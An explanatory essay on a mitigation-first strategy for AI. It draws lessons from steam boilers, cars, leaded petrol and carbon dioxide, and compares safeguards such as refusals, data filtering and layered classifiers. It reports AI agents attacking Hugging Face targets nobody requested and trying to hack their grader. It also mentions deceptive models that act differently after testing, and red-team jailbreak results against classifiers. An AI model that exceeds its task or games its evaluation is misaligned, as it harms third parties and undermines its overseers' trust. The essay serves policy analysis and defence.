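# Mitigating the harms of a general-purpose technology while amplifying its benefits: the strategy applied to AI

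## What a general-purpose technology is and what mitigation-first means

A general-purpose technology spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a strong candidate. These technologies do harm as well as good. Societies have mostly let them spread, dealt with particular harms as they found them, and encouraged the uses they wanted more of. A mitigation-first strategy takes the same approach to AI. Development and use continue while governments, companies and others reduce specific harms and promote specific benefits. The main alternatives are proposals to slow or halt the growth of AI capabilities.

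### The three features

The definition comes from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argued that a handful of technologies drive whole eras of growth and share three characteristics. Many sectors use them as inputs, they have a lot of room for technical improvement, and each improvement makes research more productive in the sectors that use them. They called the last of these innovational complementarity. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared the electricity and information technology eras, described the second characteristic in terms of cost, saying that the technology should improve over time and so keep lowering costs for its users. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists examples from steam engines and the factory system to semiconductors and the internet.

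Electricity has all three marks. It reached factories, homes, railways and farms, and the cost of generating it fell for decades. It also made possible many inventions that the builders of the first dynamos were not working on, including the radio and the home refrigerator.

The third mark makes such a technology hard to govern, because much of its value and much of its harm come from inventions that other people have yet to make. When Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, nobody could have listed the benefits or the harms of the electrical inventions that followed.

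### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the stages by which a technology comes to affect people. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call "innovation", is building products that use those methods. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider process by which adoption grows, often with changes to organisations, habits and laws.

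The stages can be decades apart. For nearly forty years after Edison's power station opened, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Firms in many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

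Harms and benefits appear mostly at the later stages because a method affects people only once someone uses it. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of the signals it relied on was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did well in testing partly because it flagged cases that physicians had already spotted. The harm came from how Epic built the product and from hospitals using it, not from the statistical method.

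Harm can also occur before there is a product to regulate. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The agents were being tested at the time, and no customer was using them.

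As of December 2026, AI has reached the stage of wide use, though invention is still ahead of application. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Its latest figure for its chatbot ChatGPT is 1.2 billion a week, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this may count some people twice. AI has also improved fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the software that the big AI companies write. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time,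 at which an agent should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about 12 hours for the best model in March. The 95% interval was wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of the test's tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research had become stronger and harder to measure. Models' judgment has lagged behind these skills. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest,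 its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The vocabulary

People who argue about AI policy use several of the same words for different things, so the words need fixing early.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines a *harm*, roughly, as an event that by default leaves someone worse off or violates one of their rights. Its example is a criminal using a language model to write emails tailored to a company's staff, and so getting into the company's confidential files. "By default" allows for later repair, so a customer whose bank refunds a theft has still suffered a harm.

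*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose that one AI-written scam email in ten thousand succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per email, or $5 million if a program sends ten million of them. This calculation relies on a count of successful scams. No such count exists for catastrophes that have never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probabilities people assign to them are personal judgments with no real basis. They compare the catastrophic failure of a misaligned AI, one that acts against its developer's or user's intent, with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then effectively ruled that out. The true risk from misaligned AI might also turn out to be zero, but it might not, so there is reason to keep measuring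 it.

*Mitigation* is any measure that reduces a harm, at any stage. For example, a developer can remove detailed virology knowledge from a model, a mail provider can filter AI-written scams, and a court can order compensation for the victims.

"Mitigation" has a different meaning here than in climate policy, where it means cutting the problem at its source by emitting less carbon dioxide. Coping with the warming that happens anyway is called adaptation. Under the climate definition of mitigation, a "mitigation-first" strategy for AI would mean building less AI, or less capable AI, which is close to the opposite of what the phrase means here.

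*Adaptation* means the same as it does for climate change, and here it is one part of mitigation. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the harm from a capability, taking its existence and spread as given. A company that trains its staff to recognise AI-written phishing emails is adapting. *Capability-modifying interventions*, such as removing the virology, change which capabilities exist or who can get them.

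*Resilience* is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover and adapt. A hospital with its own backup power has some resilience to an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid. The hospital need not have foreseen AI, because its generator works whether an attack or a storm causes the outage.

*Non-proliferation* means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls on advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it as a general policy and advocate resilience instead.

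*Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards can catch up. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds a legal speed limit, meant to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its own successors.

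A *moratorium* is a temporary or indefinite halt to a defined activity. The best-known request for one, the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A moratorium is harder to arrange than one company's decision to take more time. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position is that a credible moratorium would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

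These categories partly overlap. A mitigation-first government can ban a particular product, and a government with a moratorium on training would still want spam filters. The strategies differ in what happens to the technology as a whole while people are still arguing about its harms. Under mitigation-first, its development and use continue by default. The strategy also includes amplifying the technology's benefits, which the word "mitigation" tends to obscure. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) object to governance that only reacts and punishes, and want governments to steer the technology towards public goods as well.

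### Three premises

The case for mitigation-first rests on three premises, and all three must hold for each harm it is applied to. They could hold for email fraud and fail for another harm.

**Most harms arise through particular uses, where someone can interrupt them.** Allen and colleagues write that whether an AI system does harm or good depends on its use case. In the phishing example, a model asked for a persuasive message cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in what the sender does with the message. The mail filter, the browser warning and the bank's security checks act closer to the fraud, and they block it without stopping anyone from writing advertisements.

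A critic would say that the most important harms don't fit this pattern. Some don't come from a single use that someone could interrupt. Allen and colleagues themselves describe judges who rely on an algorithm to decide bail and hand over a little more of the decision each year. Each use may be defensible, but the courts still lose legitimacy. Other harms may start with the AI system itself, as at Hugging Face, where there was no malicious user to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the same downstream defences, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, also protect against a misaligned system. The critic doubts that those defences would hold against a much more capable one.

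**Interrupting harmful uses costs far less benefit than stopping the technology.** A little algebra helps to show what this claims. Let B be the total benefit of the technology and H its total harm if nobody does anything. Mitigation prevents a share h of the harm and gives up a share f of the benefit. If stopping gives up all of both, mitigation is the better choice when

(1 − f)B > (1 − h)H.

If mitigation prevents 80% of the harm and sacrifices 5% of the benefit, it is better than stopping unless the total harm is more than 4.75 times the total benefit. The third mark of a general-purpose technology, that it leads to further inventions, raises the total benefit, because stopping would forgo those inventions too.

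Critics can challenge this argument in several ways. The share f may be larger than it looks, because many safeguards are blunt. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, again about virology, a model that knows nothing of the subject is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease. They call this the use–misuse trade-off. If H includes human extinction, it may be so large that even a small unprevented remainder outweighs everything else. A critic can also reject the comparison altogether. A moratorium on training more capable models would leave today's models in use and postpone the rest, so it would delay benefits rather than forfeit all of B. Delay also harms people; Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. But the length of a delay is a different quantity from B, and the inequality above doesn't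 include it.

**People notice mistakes and can correct them before they become irreversible.** On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. Automated trading probably contributed, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, in part because organisations try a new system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. For example, a system that took instructions far too literally would fail at running errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

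A critic would say that this describes only mistakes that are visible and slow enough to catch. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Some harms may also be path-dependent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that sudden job losses could cause political instability that is much harder to repair than the layoffs themselves. An AI system might also behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem that AI can help detect. The Hugging Face attack did little damage and hurt no one, so a defender of the premise can count it as a mistake that came to light early, but Amodei takes it as a sign of how little time is left. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire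 internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

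## Where a harm can be stopped and what makes it tractable

Whether someone can interrupt a harm depends on the steps that lead to it. Bernardi and colleagues describe five: a developer builds an AI capability (development), people get access to it (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could do harm (use), that use harms someone (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact). Governments, companies and individuals can intervene just before each step. They call interventions before development or diffusion capability-modifying, and later ones adaptation, which they divide into avoidance, defence and remedy.

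### A phishing attack from start to finish

Their main example is a criminal who uses AI-written emails to gain access to a company's confidential files. If the company makes arms, the criminal could sell the files to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people could die as a result.

The developer has the earliest chance to stop this. It can train the model to refuse requests for deceptive emails, or to write text that other software can recognise as machine-made. It could also decline to build a model that writes persuasive personal messages, but because of the use–misuse trade-off, charities and honest salespeople would lose the tool too. At the diffusion step, the developer can release the model gradually, keep it on its own servers to filter what goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of customers who break its terms.

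If the criminal gets hold of a capable model anyway, *avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the web, and governments can prosecute people who send such emails. Prosecution happens after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because the threat of it deters criminals who have not yet sent anything.

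*Defence* means keeping the emails from working when they arrive. The company can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* means limiting the harm from a break-in that succeeds. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't rely on any of them. The government can also make working for the foreign state less attractive to the company's engineers, because documents are often of little use without people who know how to build from them.

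These labels depend on which event counts as the harm. The rule requiring a colleague's approval is defence if the harm is the break-in, but avoidance if the harm is the foreign state's use of the designs, because the break-in is then only a step towards the harm. Bernardi and colleagues suggest choosing the harm first and then placing the other steps relative to it.

The same scheme can describe harms that nobody intends. In another example from Bernardi and colleagues, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can effectively oversee very important decisions. Regulators could limit automation in some roles until there is good reason to trust the systems (avoidance), require a human to review certain decisions (defence), or remove an AI decision-maker that does harm (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as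 illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. Each one depends on somebody noticing a problem while the institutions involved are pleased with the results.

### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Every one of these measures fails some of the time, so the obvious plan is to use several. Suppose that the model's refusals, the company's mail filter and the employees' own suspicion each stop 80% of attempts. If the three fail independently of one another, the share of attempts that gets through is

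0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Three mediocre barriers would then be as good as a single barrier that stops 99.2%.

That result relies heavily on independence. All three barriers look for signs of deception in the message, and a criminal can write one that has none, such as a short note with the agenda for Thursday's meeting attached. The model has no reason to refuse, the filter has nothing to flag, and the employee expects an agenda. If a shared weakness like this defeats all three barriers in a tenth of cases, the share that gets through is

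(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

That is 13 times as many successful attacks. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would only reduce the success rate to 10.1%, whereas halving the shared weakness would reduce it to 5.8%. Testing the barriers one at a time is also misleading. Each would stop 72% of attempts, so someone who multiplied the three 28% failure rates would expect 2.2% of attempts to succeed, about a fifth of the real rate.

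A developer's safeguards all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can often remove its refusals cheaply and avoid the developer's filters and account bans. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. A bank's check on an unusual payment still works when the developer has no control over the model, because the check doesn't depend on who is running it. This is a good reason to spread safeguards along the causal chain instead of concentrating them at one step.

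The number of attempts also matters. If each email independently has a 0.8% chance of getting through, a program that sends 500 has a 98% chance of at least one success. This is tolerable for ordinary fraud, since stopping 99.2% of attempts prevents roughly 99.2% of the losses. It is much less tolerable if a single success would be a catastrophe and AI makes it easy to make many attempts.

### Conditions that make a harm tractable

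A harm is tractable when available measures can reduce it substantially at an acceptable cost to legitimate use. Six conditions make this more likely:

- People can see the harm. A customer notices when money leaves an account, but not when a lender's software has quietly offered a worse rate.
- Someone can trace the cause. Investigators can often follow a stolen password back to a particular email. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's part in a harm is often much more indirect and diffuse than the part that cigarettes play in disease.
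- People agree that it is wrong. Nobody defends bank fraud, while plenty of people defend aggressive political persuasion.
- There is a chokepoint, meaning a place that most instances of the harm have to pass through and that few parties control. Mail providers are one for phishing.
- Someone has both the duty and the means to act there.
- The damage can be repaired, or at least stops growing once the cause stops.

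A harm can fail one of these tests and still be tractable. Older technologies make it easier to judge how much each test matters, because their outcomes are known.

### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions were loud and deadly, and they left wreckage for investigators to examine. Nobody wanted the explosions, including the owners, who lost their boilers. Even so, the United States needed 33 years and three laws to get a working inspection system for steamboats alone.

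On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded as it left the shore at Cincinnati, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act that July. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a history in the Washington University Law Review, the Act required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". The local judges who chose the inspectors knew little about steamboats, and most people who understood boilers were disqualified from the job because they had a financial interest in building them.

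The next law followed another disaster. In July 1852 the Henry Clay was racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died when it was wrecked. Thirty-three days later, Congress passed an Act that required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the Sultana, which had a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 or more. The patch broke the 1852 rules, but nobody had stopped the boat from sailing. Preventing such disasters also required somebody with both the duty and the means to act, and nobody had both until Congress created a single national inspection service in 1871.

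On land, insurers supplied much of what governments did not. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, compares France and Britain. France set safety standards in 1823, when it had only about two hundred steam engines and had not yet had an accident. From 1828 a formula fixed the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3,

where t is the thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. State mining engineers inspected each boiler once a year, from the outside. Britain had no rules for industrial boilers until 1902. In 1859, however, the chief engineer of an association of boiler owners in Manchester left to found a boiler insurance company. It charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting a boiler and only 3 for insuring it. British insurers' engineers came five times a year, looked inside on one of those visits, and kept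 track of corrosion. An insurer had to pay when a boiler blew up, so it had every reason to look carefully.

In the 1860s, boilers in both countries exploded at a rate of about 6 per 10,000 a year, but the rate for insured British boilers was about 2. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would explain part of that gap. But explosions and deaths in Britain as a whole also fell in the 1870s, as insurance spread and the number of engines kept growing. Fressoz gives these rates per 10,000 boilers for 1882 to 1892:

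| Country | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

State standards in France and private inspection in Britain led to nearly the same rate of explosions. The United States had little of either for boilers on land, and its rate was far higher. Fressoz attributes part of this to the many American boilers in remote sawmills, which often had poor machinery and little supervision. An 1881 report, reprinted as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, counted 170 explosions in the country in 1880, with 259 deaths. The largest group, 47 explosions, was in sawmills and other woodworking mills, which fits Fressoz's explanation.

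The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) says an explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory proved the need for boiler laws. The society drafted rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, and it published its first Boiler Code in 1914. Some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. By the end of the century, the problem had almost disappeared. ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents* lists 9 American deaths in 1998 and 21 in 1999, even including accidents in other pressure vessels.

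None of this seems to have reduced steam's benefits much. Fressoz thinks expensive coal and later industrialisation explain France's smaller number of engines better than the thickness rule, which French industrialists complained was holding them back. The rule may even have helped bring about one invention. Its formula required very thick plates for wide boilers, and the French engineer Julien Belleville got around this by heating the water in narrow tubes. He sold the design as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy chose it for its cruisers in the 1890s.

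### Road deaths

Cars are a more mixed case, because deaths per mile fell while total deaths rose. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), the American death rate fell from 24.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024, a 95% reduction over the whole period. But Americans went from driving 55 billion miles a year to 3.3 trillion, so yearly deaths roughly tripled, from 13,253 in 1921 to 39,254 in 2024. They peaked at 55,600 in 1972.

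The rate is still falling, although it jumped from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for vehicles, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026) and projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 (*Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026).

It is hard to say how much of the long decline is due to regulation. When the first federal vehicle standard took effect in 1968, the death rate had already fallen by more than three quarters from its 1921 level, and it has fallen by a similar proportion since. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Any such figure relies on an estimate of how many people would have died in cars without the equipment, which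 nobody can observe directly. The study behind the release, by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), also compares the standards' costs with their benefits.

*Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), in The Regulatory Review, describes an earlier NHTSA study which estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts. About 92% of the total came from seat belts, airbags, stronger doors and other features that protect people once a crash is under way. If the crash is the initial harm, these features are remedies in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme. The figures show that a society can save many lives by intervening at the last link in the causal chain, even while the dangerous event remains common. They can't show that protecting people in crashes did more than preventing crashes, because NHTSA didn't estimate the effect of better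 roads or of campaigns to change how people drive.

Road deaths met most of the conditions that make a harm tractable. A crash is visible, its cause is usually traceable, and a small number of manufacturers make the cars. But manufacturers were able to make cars safer for decades before the law required them to, and the other half of the problem is millions of drivers, for whom there is no comparable point of control.

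### Leaded petrol

The difficulty with leaded petrol was seeing the harm and proving its cause. In December 1921, General Motors researchers found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a form of uneven burning that can damage engines. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere privately warned the company that the compound was poisonous. The US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered this seriously but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

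In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey soon banned sales of leaded petrol. Doctors could trace these deaths to one substance in one building. The harm to the public was harder to trace because it came from small doses that slowly affected millions of people. The federal Bureau of Mines, whose contract let General Motors control the results and when they were released, reported that the danger from lead in the streets was "seemingly remote". At a conference in 1925, the companies argued that there was no substitute, although their own researchers had found several. The Public Health Service concluded in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained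 lead.

Nobody mounted another effective challenge for about fifty years. The evidence that did most to start a worldwide movement came in 1979, when the paediatrician Herbert Needleman measured lead in schoolchildren's teeth and linked it to lower IQ and behavioural problems. A single tank of leaded fuel could also ruin a catalytic converter, the device that cleans a car's exhaust, so countries that wanted cleaner exhausts had to get rid of the lead too.

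Once governments decided to act on leaded petrol, refineries were an excellent chokepoint. Governments only had to get them to stop adding one ingredient, which had substitutes, and nobody had to drive differently. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and all of Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped by 2006. The remaining countries took another 15 years, until Algeria ended sales for cars in July 2021. The programme describes resistance from Innospec, the last company making the additive, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*.

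The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports a study of hair from 48 people, some of it kept in family scrapbooks for up to a century. Lead levels fell from as much as 100 parts per million before the phase-out of leaded petrol to 10 by 1990 and less than 1 in 2024, even though Americans were burning more petrol. Most of Utah's smelters also closed around the 1970s, so the phase-out doesn't explain the whole fall. UNEP cites an estimate that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths worldwide each year. People who were children in the 1960s can't regain the IQ points they lost, but new exposure dropped soon after lead was removed from petrol.

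### Carbon dioxide from the same engines

Carbon dioxide is the clearest failure of the four. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of emissions from fossil fuels this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) also stresses that the Iran conflict has cut oil use, so this is hardly a turning point. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use have risen, so total emissions are still going up, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The concentration in the atmosphere is set to reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its level before industrialisation.

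Boiler explosions were malfunctions, so engineers could prevent them with thicker plates, better valves and regular inspection while the engine went on doing its job. But the boilers that insurers made safe in the 1870s still emitted carbon dioxide, which burning coal produces even when the engine is working properly, and no valve could prevent that. Cars also emit carbon dioxide in normal operation. The catalytic converter removes several poisonous gases from their exhaust, partly by turning carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide.

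This difference affects almost every condition on the list. The gas is invisible and its effects arrive years later, mixed with ordinary variation in the weather. A boiler's owner has a reason to pay for inspections because an explosion would hurt them, but the damage from carbon falls on people all over the world, many not yet born, and any one owner's share of it is tiny. People also disagree about who should pay, since nearly everyone benefits from cheap energy. Mines, wells and power stations are chokepoints of a kind, but they are spread over many countries, and no authority has both a duty to the whole world and the means to close them.

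The damage from carbon dioxide also accumulates. Making every boiler in a country safe would end boiler deaths at once, but slower emissions still add to the carbon dioxide already in the air. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate. Cutting emissions by 5% every year would extend that by about three months. Removing the gas afterwards is barely possible at present. Apart from tree planting and similar methods, carbon removal worldwide offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year.

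Growth in total emissions slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before, and solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But these technologies reduce emissions by replacing the engine or its fuel. That is a much bigger change than adding a safety valve, and closer to giving up the original technology than to mitigating its harms.

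A useful question about an AI harm, then, is whether it occurs when a system fails or someone misuses it, or when the system does exactly what its customers want. The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases resembles a faulty boiler, because the hospitals that bought it had good reason to want it fixed. Phishing is similar, since banks and employers lose money to it and control some of the places where it can be stopped. The gradual handover of decisions to AI looks more like carbon dioxide, because each handover may work well and save money, and the harm comes from all of them together. A chatbot that kept people talking for longer and slowly made them lonelier could resemble leaded petrol. Its maker would profit and the damage would be hard to prove, but once it was proved, a few companies could change the design quickly.

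### The cost of learning slowly

Even the successes took decades. Britain's Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817, and boiler explosions on land killed or injured people for another 85 years before the first rules for industrial boilers. Leaded petrol stayed in use for 99 years after its invention. By the end of 1967, just before the first federal vehicle standard took effect, about 1.59 million people had died on American roads. A critic can reasonably say that a strategy with this record is a poor model for AI.

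France wrote rules for steam boilers before it had suffered a single explosion, and it doesn't seem to have lost much by doing so. The United States waited longest to set standards for boilers on land, and its explosion rate in the 1880s was about four times the French one. Brian Williamson, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), leaves France out of his history when he argues that waiting was worth it. He says regulators of steam and electricity held back until the dangers of specific applications became visible, while the technologies raised productivity, and with it incomes and life expectancy. He wants governments to treat AI the same way. He is right that nobody banned the steam engine and that the benefits were enormous.

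Much of the delay was avoidable. The Steamboat Act of 1838 could have defined "safe", and fuel companies in the 1920s could have used the alternatives to lead they already knew about. In both cases, earlier and more competent mitigation would have saved many lives without giving up steam or cars. But the delay also had commercial causes. Manufacturers fought the rules, and the companies selling leaded petrol paid for the research on its safety. Steamboats raced each other for passengers. Fressoz notes that boiler explosions rose and fell with the economic cycle, because owners in a boom pushed their boilers harder and put off repairs. AI companies also compete to be first and do much of their own safety testing, so similar delays are likely unless somebody works to prevent them.

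A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct it for every customer within days, while an old boiler might stay in service for decades. That should make learning faster with AI. But even the worst boiler explosion was limited in size. The explosion on the Sultana killed some 1,700 people, and it did not make other steamboats more dangerous. Legislators could get the law wrong twice and still have time to write a third one. Neither the network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears nor an AI system that people could no longer switch off would be limited in that way. With harms like these, governments can't count on a series of smaller disasters to show them which rules work.

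## Reducing harm through the design of models and products

Design measures come earliest in the causal chain, so a developer can put them in place before anyone gets hurt. This makes them especially valuable against harms too large to learn about through trial and error. Their main weakness is that the developer has to judge what a user intends from very little evidence, often a single line of text.

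### Refusals and missing knowledge

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any document, including a recipe for poison. To make it refuse harmful requests, the developer trains it further on example requests. When the model declines a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, training adjusts its parameters to make that kind of response more likely, and when it does the reverse, to make it less likely. After enough examples, the model also declines harmful requests that weren't in the training set.

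Refusals work best when a request's wording reveals its purpose. A nurse and a poisoner can both ask how much paracetamol is fatal, and the model has to treat them alike. Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so people keep finding ways to extract it, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers rely more on separate filters around the model to stop determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared filters guarding two different models. They expected the choice of model to matter little, because earlier work had found that the filters mainly determine how well the whole system resists attack.

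Filtering the training data goes further than training a model to refuse requests, because it keeps the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Before training starts, the developer uses software to find and remove documents that contain, say, methods for making a virus more infectious. A jailbreak then can't extract those methods, and neither can someone who steals the model, unless they teach it the missing material. Bernardi and colleagues note that unlearning, a related technique that removes knowledge after training, is harder to undo than many other safeguards.

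Filtering training data only helps with harms that depend on specialised knowledge, so it doesn't help against phishing. A filtered model can also pick up the missing facts from a web page it reads during a task. Filtering also removes the knowledge for every user. A developer can lift a refusal for a hospital's virologists, but it would have to train the model further to give them the missing knowledge.

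### Classifiers

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on the list. Sharma and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) tested the first version on 5,000 real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

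Cunningham and colleagues then looked for a design that needed less computing and was harder to get around. Their final system starts with a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already done most of the work. It sends about 5.5% of traffic, the exchanges it scores as most suspicious, to a larger classifier. The classifier examines the request and the answer together, since a harmful answer can look innocent without the question. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

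This combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a collection of past attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so they are less likely to share a weakness.

To test each design, the researchers asked people to find a single attack method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They also measured how much ordinary traffic each design would refuse, using a month of real requests from December 2025 for the final design.

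| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

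The final design saves a great deal of computing, but the gain for legitimate users is smaller. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% the older design had in the paper's own run. The paper instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the reduction look larger.

The gain in security is hard to judge from a single weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs, which is somewhat firmer evidence of an improvement, although the questions and the rewards for testers changed between rounds.

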